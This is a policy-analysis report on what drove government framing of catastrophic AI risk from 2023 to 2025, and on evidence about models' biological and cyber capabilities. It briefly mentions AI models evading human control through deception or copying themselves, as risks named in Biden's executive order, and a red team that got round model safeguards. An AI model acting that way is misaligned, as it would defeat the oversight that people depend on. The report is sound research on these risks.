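# Changes of Government or New Evidence: What Drove Official Framing of Catastrophic AI Risk, 2023–2025

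## What counts as official risk framing, and how could one tell what changed it?

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence causes harm on the scale of mass casualties or worse, either through misuse or because people lose control of it. In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England and warned that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" (UK government, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). In July 2025, the White House published an AI Action Plan that begins with a "race to achieve global dominance". The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reprinted much of the plan with comments in *Noteworthy* (2025).

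In the twenty months between those two texts, British voters replaced a Conservative government with a Labour one, and Donald Trump succeeded Joe Biden as US president. AI models also became more capable, experts published new assessments, and competition with China intensified. Any of these could have led governments to shift from warning of catastrophe to talking about opportunity and national security.

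In this report, existential risk is the part of catastrophic risk that concerns human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot reliably stop or correct them. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, so the term covered different models in 2025 than it did at the Bletchley summit in 2023. New evidence means test results, incidents and expert assessments that became available after the earlier official statement.

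Two public bodies and one document also come up often. The UK founded its AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023 to test advanced models and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The International AI Safety Report is an expert assessment, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, that governments commissioned at Bletchley.

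### One hazard in two frames

The political communication scholar Robert Entman gave the usual definition of framing, which is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient" (quoted in Willamette University's *Selection and Salience (Entman)*). When people frame a hazard, they define the problem, assign a cause, make a moral judgment and suggest a remedy. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a hazard and still frame it differently.

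Biological weapons are a good example. At Bletchley, governments listed biotechnology among the fields where the "safety risks" of frontier AI concerned them most. They attributed these risks to intentional misuse and unintended problems of control, and said nobody fully understood what the models could do. They proposed shared research, testing by developers and international cooperation.

Fifteen months later, British ministers described the same hazard in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the UK government press release that announced AISI's new name. They listed chemical and biological weapons among "serious AI risks with security implications", alongside cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. They now attributed the danger to hostile or criminal users, and their remedy was closer work with the Home Office, defence scientists and the national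 security community. The hazard was just as deadly in this account, but it no longer included accidents or a model that acts against its operators.

That contrast is real, but judging by vocabulary alone would exaggerate it. In official use, "safety" covers harm from AI generally, including accidents and loss of control, while "security" stresses hostile use and national defence. Governments used both words from the start. Biden's Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), referred to AI's "most pressing security risks", and its definition of a dangerous model included the ability to evade human control through deception. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) stated that "both AI safety and security are in scope". Ten days after the institute was renamed, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, wrote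 to a parliamentary committee that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users (Kyle, 2025).

Official risk framing therefore includes which harms a government's own texts and institutions name, how serious they say those harms are, and what they weigh against them, as well as the terms they use. Governments were already emphasizing AI's benefits in 2023, when the Bletchley Declaration opened with its "enormous global opportunities", so much of what needs explaining is a change in the relative weight they gave to risks and benefits.

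### The sequence of events

A change of government means a new governing party or president. A new leader from the same party does not count, as when Liz Truss and then Rishi Sunak succeeded Boris Johnson in the UK in 2022. The two cases between 2023 and 2025 are the UK in July 2024 and the US in January 2025.

The timeline starts with *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), a white paper (a formal statement of policy) from Sunak's UK government. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy from the Centre for the Governance of AI, covers most of what followed. The exact dates for AISI's founding come from a ministerial letter, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023), and those of the summits come from CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*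 gives the dates when Biden's order was signed and revoked.

| Date | Event | Change of government |
|---|---|---|
| 29 March 2023 | UK white paper on AI regulation | |
| 26 October 2023 | Sunak announces AISI; its founding paper follows on 2 November | |
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110 | |
| 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley summit and declaration | |
| February 2024 | UK ministers accept that binding rules for the most capable models may become necessary | |
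| May 2024 | Interim version of the International AI Safety Report | |
| 21–22 May 2024 | Seoul summit | |
| July 2024 | Labour wins the UK general election | **UK: Conservative to Labour** |
| November 2024 | Trump wins the US presidential election | |
| January 2025 | UK government publishes its AI Opportunities Action Plan | |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump takes office and revokes Order 14110 | **US: Biden to Trump** |
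| January 2025 | The Chinese company DeepSeek releases its R1 model | |
| 23 January 2025 | Trump signs Executive Order 14179 on American AI leadership | |
| January 2025 | First full International AI Safety Report | |
| 10–11 February 2025 | Paris summit; the US and UK do not sign its statement | |
| 14 February 2025 | UK renames AISI | |
| June 2025 | US renames its institute CAISI | |
| 23 July 2025 | White House publishes the AI Action Plan | |

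### Rival explanations and what each predicts

The simplest explanation is that official texts changed because new governments brought different beliefs, supporters and grudges. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of how AI executives talk about their technology, treats Trump's election as "a pivotal moment" in a move from safety to action.

Another possibility is that officials changed their framing because of new evidence. Such evidence could justify softer warnings only if it made catastrophe look less likely or less severe. Evidence that models were getting better at helping people make weapons would justify a sharper focus on hostile use, but not silence about risk.

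Other pressures can act on a government whoever leads it. One is the need for growth. Ritchie and colleagues describe a Labour government that had promised the highest sustained growth in the G7, had little room to tax or borrow, and looked to AI for help. Another is competition with China, which the European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit* blames for the retreat from safety at Paris. Companies can also exert pressure, by lobbying or simply because they could invest elsewhere. Kyle spoke of a need for "humility" and "statecraft" towards firms that outspend the British state on innovation. A government may also adjust its language to suit an ally, which Ritchie and colleagues tentatively suggest as a reason for AISI's new name.

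These accounts can be true together. DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025), an analysis written as the Paris summit closed, names both new leadership and the search for economic growth. But the accounts predict different evidence in four places an outsider can check.

| | If a change of government drove the move | If new evidence drove it | If pressures on any government drove it |
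|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Framing moves soon after the handover, and not before | Framing moves after a finding or incident, in the direction it points | Framing moves as the pressure builds, before or after an election |
| Countries whose government did not change | They stay roughly where they were | They move in a similar way, since most of the evidence is public | They move if they face the same pressure |
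| Reasons officials give | The predecessor's mistakes; the new leader's programme and values | Findings about what AI can do or has done | Growth, investment and rivalry; rarely lobbying or deference to an ally |
| Working programmes | The new team closes or redirects its predecessor's work | Staff and money follow the hazards that now look worse | Names and planned rules change, while technical testing may carry on |

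**Timing** is the easiest of these to check, and it complicates the simplest account. South Korea's government had dropped "safety" from the name of the Seoul summit by May 2024, before either change of government. In July 2024, *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* (Pouget, 2024) described a French government that had signed the international warnings while playing them down. Trump's later victory cannot have caused either. In Britain, Labour came to power promising binding regulation of the companies that build the most powerful models. Ministers renamed AISI seven months later, 25 days after Trump's inauguration, so if a change of government explains the new name, it may have been the American one.

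**Countries without a change of government** serve as a comparison group, but only if one classifies them correctly. DFRLab counts Brussels among the capitals with new leadership and calls Ursula von der Leyen "recently installed" as president of the European Commission. She had led the Commission since 2019 and had just begun a second term, so it belongs in the comparison group, as does France, where Emmanuel Macron was president throughout.

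Pouget reports that a government-appointed French commission largely dismissed frontier risks as hype, and that its leader was also organising the Paris summit. Comparing the Bletchley text with the Paris text can therefore easily mislead, because it partly compares a British host with a French one. It is fairer to compare each government's statements with its own earlier ones, preferably in documents of the same kind, because a press release, an executive order and a declaration negotiated by dozens of delegations leave very different amounts of room for warnings.

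**Stated reasons** are worth considering, since officials sometimes mean what they say. In Order 14179 (Federal Register, 2025), Trump cited American leadership and freedom from "ideological bias", but no finding about risk. Those reasons fit a change of government, and partly competition. Kyle's reasons are harder to classify. In the press release on AISI's new name, he spoke of growing the economy and protecting citizens from hostile users. In his letter ten days later, he also pointed to Bengio's report and a "clear upward trend" over 18 months in the capabilities that matter most to national security. Both statements may be sincere, but the first was for the press and the second was for a committee that scrutinises his department. A reason that refers to evidence can at least be checked against what was known on that date. If ministers don't mention lobbying or an ally's wishes, that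 proves very little, because they would have reason to keep quiet about either.

**Working programmes** are the most demanding test, because a testing team costs much more than a new name. AISI's founding paper provides a baseline, listing four areas in which British officials planned evaluations: capabilities that could help malicious users, effects on society, the strength of a system's safeguards, and loss of control. One can check which of these evaluations continued after AISI was renamed.

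Accounts differ on whether AISI's work changed. Kyle promised that it "won't change", and Ritchie and colleagues judge that the institute's fundamental objectives stayed the same. The legal scholar Mando Rachovitsa argues the opposite in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, writing that the British and American institutes now work only on security risks and that AISI has replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" in its public materials. They may be looking at different parts of the baseline, since an institute can drop its work on bias while keeping its work on weapons.

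In the United States, there is some sign of continuity despite the new language. In *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House assigned CAISI to evaluate frontier models for cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. The Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* notes a similar provision in the National Security Memorandum on AI, issued under Biden.

### Why the causes are hard to separate

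Two changes of government give little basis for inferring what caused a change in framing. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compared six arrangements for governing AI, including AISI, and warned that six cases "support pattern identification, not causal inference". That warning applies even more strongly when there are only two cases.

The two were not independent either. If British ministers chose the word "security" with Washington in mind, then the renaming is partly an effect of the American election and cannot count as a separate observation. Joint statements have the same problem, because one government can get a phrase removed even if every other government's view is unchanged. The European Policy Centre reports that the American delegation at the Paris summit objected to references to existential risk.

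The timing makes it even harder to tell what changed the framing. Trump's election, DeepSeek's release and the Paris summit all fell within about three months, so anyone drafting a policy in mid-February 2025 had all three in mind. DeepSeek's model was new evidence about what a Chinese company could build, but it also added to the pressure to compete, so an official who cited it could have been responding to either.

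The dates help separate some of the possible causes. Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on his first day in office, too early for the reaction to DeepSeek to have played much part. His victory cannot explain what Korean and French officials did before November 2024, though the pressures he later faced may have influenced them too. The most useful further case is from 2026, outside the period, when Trump signed Executive Order 14409. According to the Congressional Research Service, that order aims to expand voluntary oversight of advanced models on national security grounds and includes some tasks similar to those in Order 14110. Trump was president for both decisions, so a change of government cannot explain the difference between them.

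## Why did catastrophic risk enter official policy in 2023?

Catastrophic risk entered official policy under leaders who were already in office, so a change of government cannot explain why the warnings began. Rishi Sunak had been prime minister since October 2022, and Joe Biden had been president since January 2021. In the same week of autumn 2023, Sunak hosted the Bletchley summit and Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The shift is clearest in Britain, where Sunak's ministers had set out a very different view of AI seven months earlier.

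### The British view in March 2023

The UK government's white paper of 29 March 2023 was above all a plan for growth. In the foreword, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, wrote that Britain should become an "AI superpower" and that heavy-handed rules could stifle innovation. Ministers set out five principles, covering safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and people's ability to contest decisions, and asked existing regulators to apply them without new legislation. They wanted to regulate the uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. Ritchie and colleagues note that ministers thought it "premature" to write rules for foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

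Ministers illustrated the dangers of AI with deepfake pornography, a chatbot that recommends a dangerous activity, a biased credit check, household devices that record private conversations, disinformation, and phishing by hackers with little skill. These could ruin a person's life, but they were far from catastrophic. Existential risk came up in a box explaining why the government needed a central team to monitor AI risks across the economy. The box used the example of artificial general intelligence, a system that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Ministers classed it with biosecurity as a "high impact but low probability" risk, and added that a pro-innovation approach means tolerating some risk.

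British politicians had known about the idea of catastrophic AI risk for years before Sunak's government made it central to policy in 2023. In 2018 a House of Lords committee considered superintelligent machines and concluded that the real risks of AI were "far more mundane". Boris Johnson asked the UN General Assembly in 2019 whether AI would bring helpful robots or "pink-eyed terminators", but little policy followed. His government's National AI Strategy of 2021 concentrated on bias, transparency and jobs, and a section near the end proposed future work on catastrophic dangers.

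### From the white paper to the summit

Around the time of the white paper, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter. Its signatories called for a six-month pause in training any model larger than GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released. They also wanted new regulatory authorities and clear liability for harm caused by AI. The signatories included the British computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technology investor Ian Hogarth and Elon Musk.

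Some of this reached Parliament quickly. The Conservative MP Damian Collins cited the letter and argued that companies should have to show that their systems are safe. In the Lords, the Liberal Democrat Tim Clement-Jones predicted that the white paper would amount to "toothless exhortation".

On 30 May 2023 another non-profit, the Center for AI Safety, released a one-sentence statement calling for the "risk of extinction from AI" to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI who had recently left Google so that he could speak freely, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to Ritchie and colleagues, the three executives met Sunak that month, discussed how severe the existential risk was, and argued that Britain could lead an international summit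 on governing AI.

Sunak announced the summit in June. He wanted Britain to be "not just the intellectual home but the geographical home" of global AI safety regulation. On the eve of the event, ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) described policymakers that June as "in a state of panic" after the extinction letter.

Sunak also redirected money and staff to AI safety, so the change went well beyond wording. His government had earlier announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, mainly to build Britain's own AI capabilities and encourage businesses and public services to use AI. The original plan included safety, and ministers hoped to make Britain a "standard bearer" for it. In June, Sunak put Hogarth in charge and made safety the taskforce's main business. Ministers later renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce, and in November it became AISI.

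Before the summit, Donelan's department and the Government Office for Science published reports that the UK government later credited with laying the groundwork for international agreement on how to evaluate AI safety. Officials concluded that they had too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future frontier AI. This cautious finding is compatible with the white paper's "low probability".

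Sunak drew on the same uncertainty in a speech at the Royal Society on 26 October. He pointed out that only the developers of frontier models were testing them, and that even the developers did not fully understand them. He said that governments should not rely on companies "marking their own homework". But he declined to propose new rules, saying that the UK's answer was "not to rush to regulate" and asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand.

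Sunak's government changed its account of the danger and paid for public testing, but kept its March policy on legislation. Peter Kyle, then the Labour opposition's technology spokesman, responded to the Bletchley summit by calling Sunak an "inaction man" and demanding binding requirements for companies that build powerful AI. At that point Labour wanted to go further on catastrophic risk than the Conservative government did.

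### Who or what persuaded Sunak?

*Generative AI, generating crisis* (Cheung, 2025) is the most direct academic study of the British turn. It starts with the release of well-known generative models in late 2022 and early 2023 and the widespread talk of "existential threats" that followed. Cheung used a form of policy analysis that examines how people's descriptions of a problem affect what governments do about it. The study found that British policymakers changed their approach in response to a perceived crisis, which people had framed as a threat to humanity's public interest. Cheung describes the ability to set the agenda in this way as a distinct form of power in the digital era.

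This supports the view that framing mattered in 2023, but a perceived crisis can also be real. Research designed to trace ideas in one country will struggle to show whether ministers would have acted anyway once they had seen GPT-4.

Press accounts from September 2023 gave a more personal explanation, linking several of the people involved to effective altruism. This movement tries to work out how to do the most good, and one influential wing prioritises preventing human extinction. Donors from the movement had funded three of the four organisations the taskforce had just named as partners, including the Center for AI Safety. Hogarth had invested in Anthropic. Matt Clifford, who prepared the summit for Sunak, had encouraged people at an effective altruism conference to take jobs in government. A government spokesperson disputed that the movement had influenced AI policy and said Clifford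 was not one of its core members.

Critics argued that this focus on catastrophic risk benefited AI companies. In their view, if the main danger comes from future models, governments need to consult the firms that will build them, and problems with existing products can wait. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* argues that in 2023, concern about existential risk often eclipsed material harms that companies were already causing and drew attention away from enforcing existing law. Cheung (2024), in *Regulating Generative AI Threats and Social Commons in the Public Interest*, repeated the technology critic Meredith Whittaker's question of why developers don't pause if they believe AI is so dangerous and are able to stop.

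Others objected because they wanted less caution. Daniel Castro and Hodan Omaar, two think-tank analysts quoted in ITPro's *The UK government’s AI goals are being stifled by ‘apocalyptic concerns’*, wrote that Britain had taken an "expedient but misguided path" away from its own pro-innovation plan. They worried that safety initiatives would slow the adoption of useful AI. The AI Now Institute, by contrast, wanted governments to hold companies to account for present harms. Yet both camps thought existential risk had taken over the agenda in 2023, and regretted it.

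Timing is the best argument against the lobbying explanation. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk who identifies as an effective altruist, pointed out that groups like his had petitioned governments for years. He attributed governments' response to a worsening world rather than to better lobbying. Lobbying that had gone on for years cannot by itself explain why ministers responded in the summer of 2023. By then ChatGPT had attracted 100 million monthly users, GPT-4 was available, and one of the field's founders had left his job to warn about AI.

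However, lobbying had also changed. Think tank campaigners had long made their case, but it was new for a prime minister to discuss extinction with the heads of three leading AI companies.

I think the new models explain why governments acted in 2023 at all, while advisers and companies help to explain why Britain concentrated on extinction and frontier models rather than jobs, bias or copyright. Several governments acted within a year of ChatGPT's release. Ulnicane's *Governance fix* examines the British summit, a G7 process and reports by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development as the first international initiatives dedicated to generative AI. The European Parliament had seen the same chatbots, but in June 2023 it voted to make providers of general-purpose AI share more information with the businesses that build on their systems.

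National ambition also played a part, as the companies' proposal suited a government that was already looking for a leading role. In the March white paper, ministers had promised to shape international governance and strengthen Britain's position as a global leader in AI, and the Lords committee had in 2018 suggested a London summit. Britain lacked America's influence over the industry and the EU's large market, but it could bring people together.

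Ritchie and colleagues wrote this history at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which the press accounts describe as close to both the movement and the AI labs. One of the three, Markus Anderljung, was also the lead author of a 2023 paper that helped popularise regulating frontier AI. Their dates are easy to check, but their explanation of why things happened calls for caution because it comes from people who took part in the debate.

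### What the governments at Bletchley agreed

In the text published by the UK government, the signatories warned only of the "potential" for catastrophic harm, "either deliberate or unintentional", from the most significant capabilities of frontier models. They did not estimate how likely such harm was or when it might happen, and they did not use the words "extinction" or "existential". Sunak had discussed existential risk with the companies, but the governments agreed on the broader and less dramatic idea of catastrophe.

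The words "deliberate or unintentional" covered loss of control as well as misuse. The signatories named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of concern, and disinformation as a risk that frontier AI could amplify.

The Bletchley Declaration also left room for governments with other priorities. Before turning to frontier AI, the signatories called fairness, bias, privacy and human rights "critically important". They recognised the value of "pro-innovation and proportionate" regulation, language in keeping with the March white paper. Each country could classify risks according to its own circumstances and laws. The signatories put a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety on the developers of the most powerful systems and encouraged them to be open about their plans for testing and reducing dangers, but nobody accepted a legal duty.

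The range of signatories was the main achievement. The 28 countries included the United States and China, as well as India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Israel, Nigeria, Kenya and Indonesia. New Zealand joined in October 2024. The UK government (2023) called the agreement a "world-first agreement". Some Conservatives had opposed inviting China, but Sunak's team thought an agreement without China would mean much less.

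Agreement narrowed once the talks turned to practical work, as it was evidently easier to sign a sentence about catastrophe than to let other governments help test AI models. On the second day, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), ten countries and the EU met leading AI companies to discuss testing models together. The United States, France, Japan and South Korea took part, as did OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. China, India and Brazil did not, nor did any African country.

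The summit produced the International AI Safety Report and AISI, both of which mattered later. Ministers told the UK Parliament that AISI would give the public sector its own capacity for safety testing and research. At about the same time, the US founded an AI Safety Institute within its federal technical standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Britain committed £100 million to its institute, far more than the US or the EU gave theirs.

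### What Biden ordered

Biden's order went further than the Bletchley text because it placed duties on companies. For the main duties, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over private industry for national defence. The order, published in the Federal Register, gave the commerce secretary 90 days to start requiring reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model".

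The definition covered large general-purpose models that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Biden gave three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software weaknesses automatically; and evading human control through deception. Models with safeguards against misuse still met the definition.

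Officials cannot know what a model can do before a company has trained it. Biden therefore used computing power as a temporary proxy for a model's abilities, until the commerce secretary could set better technical conditions. Computing power is measured here by the number of arithmetic operations used in training, which is enormous for a large model.

| What triggered the duty | Interim threshold | What the company had to report |
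|---|---|---|
| Training a general-purpose model | More than 10²⁶ operations | Training plans, security measures, who held the model's weights, and safety test results |
| Training a model mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10²³ operations | The same |
| Owning a large computing cluster | Capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second, with very fast links between machines | Its existence, location and total computing power |

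The weights in the first row are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. A cluster with exactly the listed capacity, running perfectly, would need a million seconds, or about twelve days, to reach the model threshold of 10²⁶ operations. For models trained on biological data, Biden set the threshold a thousand times lower, so that much smaller specialised systems would also fall under the rule.

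No company had yet trained a model above the general threshold. Ritchie and colleagues say the duty applied to systems more advanced than any that existed at the time. The EU AI Act's threshold was ten times lower, and a handful of models already met it when officials proposed it. Biden was preparing for the next generation of models and had not concluded that the current one was dangerous.

The test results came from "red-teaming", in which people attack a system to find its flaws. NIST had 270 days to write guidelines for it. In the meantime, companies had to report any tests they had already run on four dangers: help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy or spread itself. They also had to describe their safety measures, but they did not need permission to train or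 release models.

Biden used a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, to cover foreign customers of American cloud companies. He ordered the commerce secretary to propose rules requiring these companies to report any foreign person who used their computers to train a large model that could help with cyber-attacks.

Biological weapons received the most detailed treatment. Biden told the Department of Homeland Security to evaluate how AI could help people make weapons of mass destruction, and told the Pentagon to commission a study of biosecurity from the National Academies, which advise the government on science. White House science officials had 180 days to write a framework under which companies that make DNA and other genetic material to order would screen both the sequences and the customers. Agencies that fund life-science research would then require their grantees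 to buy from suppliers that followed it. The reasoning was that a model might help someone design a pathogen, but that person would probably still have to order the genetic material from a supplier.

These provisions made up a small part of the order. The whole section on safety and security filled about eight of 36 printed pages, and it also covered labelling AI-generated images and protecting infrastructure. Of Biden's eight guiding principles, only the first was mainly about the safety and security of AI systems. The others concerned innovation and competition, workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and American leadership abroad. In the opening paragraph, Biden listed fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, lost jobs and weak competition before national security.

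The order's breadth makes its later revocation harder to interpret. When Trump revoked it through Executive Order 14148, as recorded in a note in the U.S. Code, he removed its rules about catastrophic risk together with a much larger programme on civil rights, labour and consumer protection. A president could object strongly to that programme without having any view on catastrophic risk.

### How much had anyone measured?

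In 2023 governments had very little measured evidence of catastrophic risk, and the official texts reflect this. In the white paper, ministers wrote that researchers had reached no consensus on how foundation models work, what risks they pose or even what they can do. At Bletchley, governments cited poor understanding of the technology as a reason for concern. Biden cited no test results in the sections of his executive order on frontier models and biological weapons, and instead ordered others to produce them.

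Anyone could see that the models were improving quickly. ChatGPT and GPT-4 could write, program and answer questions on a huge range of subjects, and the white paper already described hackers with little technical knowledge using such models for phishing. This was good evidence of general ability and some everyday harm, but it did not show that a model could escape human control or help someone kill thousands of people.

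The rest consisted of warnings from experts, whose assessments count as new evidence under the definition used here and should not be dismissed. Hinton gave up a job at Google to warn about the technology he helped to invent, and a minister who cannot judge the technical arguments has good reason to take that seriously. The chief executives' warnings are harder to interpret, because a warning about extinction also advertises how powerful their products may become. The statement that Hinton and the three executives signed in May contained no probability, timescale or explanation of how extinction would come about, so beyond the names of its signatories it gave ministers little basis for judging how worried to be.

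The order of events suggests that the warnings mattered more than the models. OpenAI had already released GPT-4 when ministers published the white paper, which discusses large language models at some length. Between late March and June, the biggest new development was prominent people's reaction to the technology. The argument is limited because civil servants spend months drafting a white paper and may have had no time to take account of a model released two weeks before publication.

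Experts took catastrophic AI risk seriously in 2023, but nobody had measured it, and much of what the two governments did suited that situation. They founded institutes to test models, made companies share results, and commissioned a scientific report. None of these steps depended on believing that catastrophe was likely. Because the risk was unmeasured, the official warnings of 2023 rested mostly on expert opinion and on the absence of reassuring evidence. A later government could therefore play them down without contradicting any test results from that year.

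## What did the evidence on catastrophic risk show between 2023 and 2025?

Researchers made most of the measurements after governments had issued their warnings. Between November 2023 and July 2025, they found that AI models were getting better at tasks that could contribute to a catastrophe, most clearly in biology. Nobody measured how likely a catastrophe was. A model that does well in a test on growing viruses has a dangerous ability, but the chance of an attack also depends on who can use the model and whether they can do the laboratory work without getting caught.

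Governments may also have known more than they published. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) notes that much of the research on biological and chemical risk is classified. Outsiders can therefore compare official wording only with the public record.

### Biological and chemical weapons

Anyone can already find dangerous biological information online, so researchers ask how much a model adds to what an internet search provides, which they call "uplift". Two teams published measurements of uplift in January 2024, and neither found a statistically significant effect.

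The first study came from RAND, an American research organisation that advises governments. For *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had 12 teams of three people play attackers, such as a doomsday cult or a private military company. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to plan a biological attack. Four teams had only the internet, while the other eight also had one of two language models from the summer of 2023. Experts in biology and security then scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless).

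Plans made with a model's help scored 0.22 points lower on average than plans made without one. If the models made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). None of the plans, with or without AI, was good enough to carry out.

That result is less reassuring than it sounds. With so few teams, the figures imply a margin of error of about one point either way. The models could have improved the plans by as much as three-quarters of a point, or made them more than a point worse. One model refused so many questions that its users went back to Google. The best plan came from an extra team skilled at getting round models' safeguards, but its score came mainly from careful reading of academic papers.

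OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger test. The company recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 people who had taken at least one university course in biology. Half of each group used only the internet, and the other half also used GPT-4. The biologists given GPT-4 had a version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Participants completed five written tasks covering the process from the initial idea for a biological threat to its release.

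Access to GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 for the biologists and by 0.25 for the students. OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift" and reported that the increases were not statistically significant. OpenAI was testing its own product, but it said it did not know how large an effect would be meaningful.

Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that neither result was conclusive. Critics had objected to a correction OpenAI applied, without which the improvement would have been statistically significant. OpenAI's scoring was also harsh, since a participant who missed an early step could lose credit for later ones and score about the same as someone who knew nothing. Neither study had participants try to make a weapon; RAND's teams only planned attacks, and OpenAI's participants only gathered information.

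The evidence had moved little by May 2024, when 75 experts published the interim version of the assessment commissioned at Bletchley. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) reported "no strong evidence" that existing models could help people develop biological weapons, but added that future large-scale threats were hard to rule out. No published study had tested whether models helped people with practical laboratory work. In July 2024, according to *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024), scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory began studying how well OpenAI's GPT-4o could guide people through standard laboratory tasks such as growing cells.

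The evidence changed in September 2024, when OpenAI introduced o1, an early "reasoning model" that generates a long series of intermediate steps before answering. Evaluators rated its plans for producing biological weapons above those of experts with doctorates 72% of the time. They preferred its laboratory instructions 80% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-4. Some of its plans contained details the evaluators could not find online. OpenAI concluded that o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce known biological threats, and raised its rating of the biological risk from "low" to "medium".

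These results left many questions unanswered. OpenAI had not tested whether o1 helped novices, although much of the concern about AI is that it could help people without training make such weapons. The model's instructions often left out crucial safety details, such as when an experiment would produce an explosive substance. Even someone with an excellent plan would still need materials and practical skill.

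History suggests that those obstacles are large. Mouton and colleagues cite a database of 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years, of which only 36 involved a biological weapon, with a median death toll of zero. But this record is a poor guide if AI can supply what earlier attackers lacked. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo failed in its attempt to use botulinum toxin because its members did not understand the bacterium, and a good model might provide that sort of knowledge.

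The full assessment of January 2025 also covered specialised AI tools for designing molecules. Researchers had used software meant to make chemicals less toxic to make them more toxic. Other researchers tested the screening that DNA suppliers use to spot dangerous orders, a safeguard that Biden had tried to strengthen in his executive order. Some of the screening software missed many sequences that AI tools had redesigned to look unfamiliar. They found that updated software could catch about 97% of these sequences, so suppliers could largely fix the problem.

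In the spring of 2025, researchers reported that models could also outperform specialists at solving practical problems in writing. They asked models and virologists to work out what had gone wrong in laboratory procedures, and the best model did better than 94% of the experts. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) included this result in an October update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, but cautioned that many studies in the field lacked peer review or independent replication, and that experts still disagreed about whether current models would substantially help a realistic attacker.

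By then, three companies had added safeguards without waiting for that argument to end. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protection against theft of the model and new restrictions to stop people using it to develop weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need these measures, but could not rule it out after testing. OpenAI took similar precautions with ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August because it could not rule out that they could help a novice create a biological weapon, though it had no definitive evidence that they could. Google DeepMind added safeguards to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after its tests produced what the company considered an early warning sign.

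"We cannot rule it out" is a much weaker claim than "it can be done", but it is still a large change from January 2024, when OpenAI could report at most a mild benefit from GPT-4. The companies' decisions are also stronger evidence than their executives' signatures on the 2023 extinction statement, because safeguards cost money and can annoy customers. However, each company chose its own tests and its own threshold for acting.

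### Cyber attack

The evidence on hacking followed a similar course, although models started out less capable. In May 2024, Bengio reported that models could break into a highly insecure website but could not carry out longer attacks that required planning. There was no substantial evidence that they could automate sophisticated work.

Eight months later, the results were much stronger. In a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, GPT-4o found 21% of the software vulnerabilities and o1 found 79%. Google had used an AI system to find a previously unknown flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, which was then repaired. But without guidance, models still failed every hacking exercise that had taken the best human teams more than 11 minutes. Bengio noted that no published system had broken into a real network by itself, and OpenAI still rated o1 as low risk for cybersecurity.

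The danger is harder to judge from these scores than from the biological ones, because defenders need the same skills. In a later round of the DARPA competition, one AI system found 77% of the vulnerabilities the organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code, and fixed 61% of them. A large software company can use such a tool to repair its products before anyone attacks them, but a hospital with old computers and a small security budget may take months to install the repair, and remains open to attack until it does.

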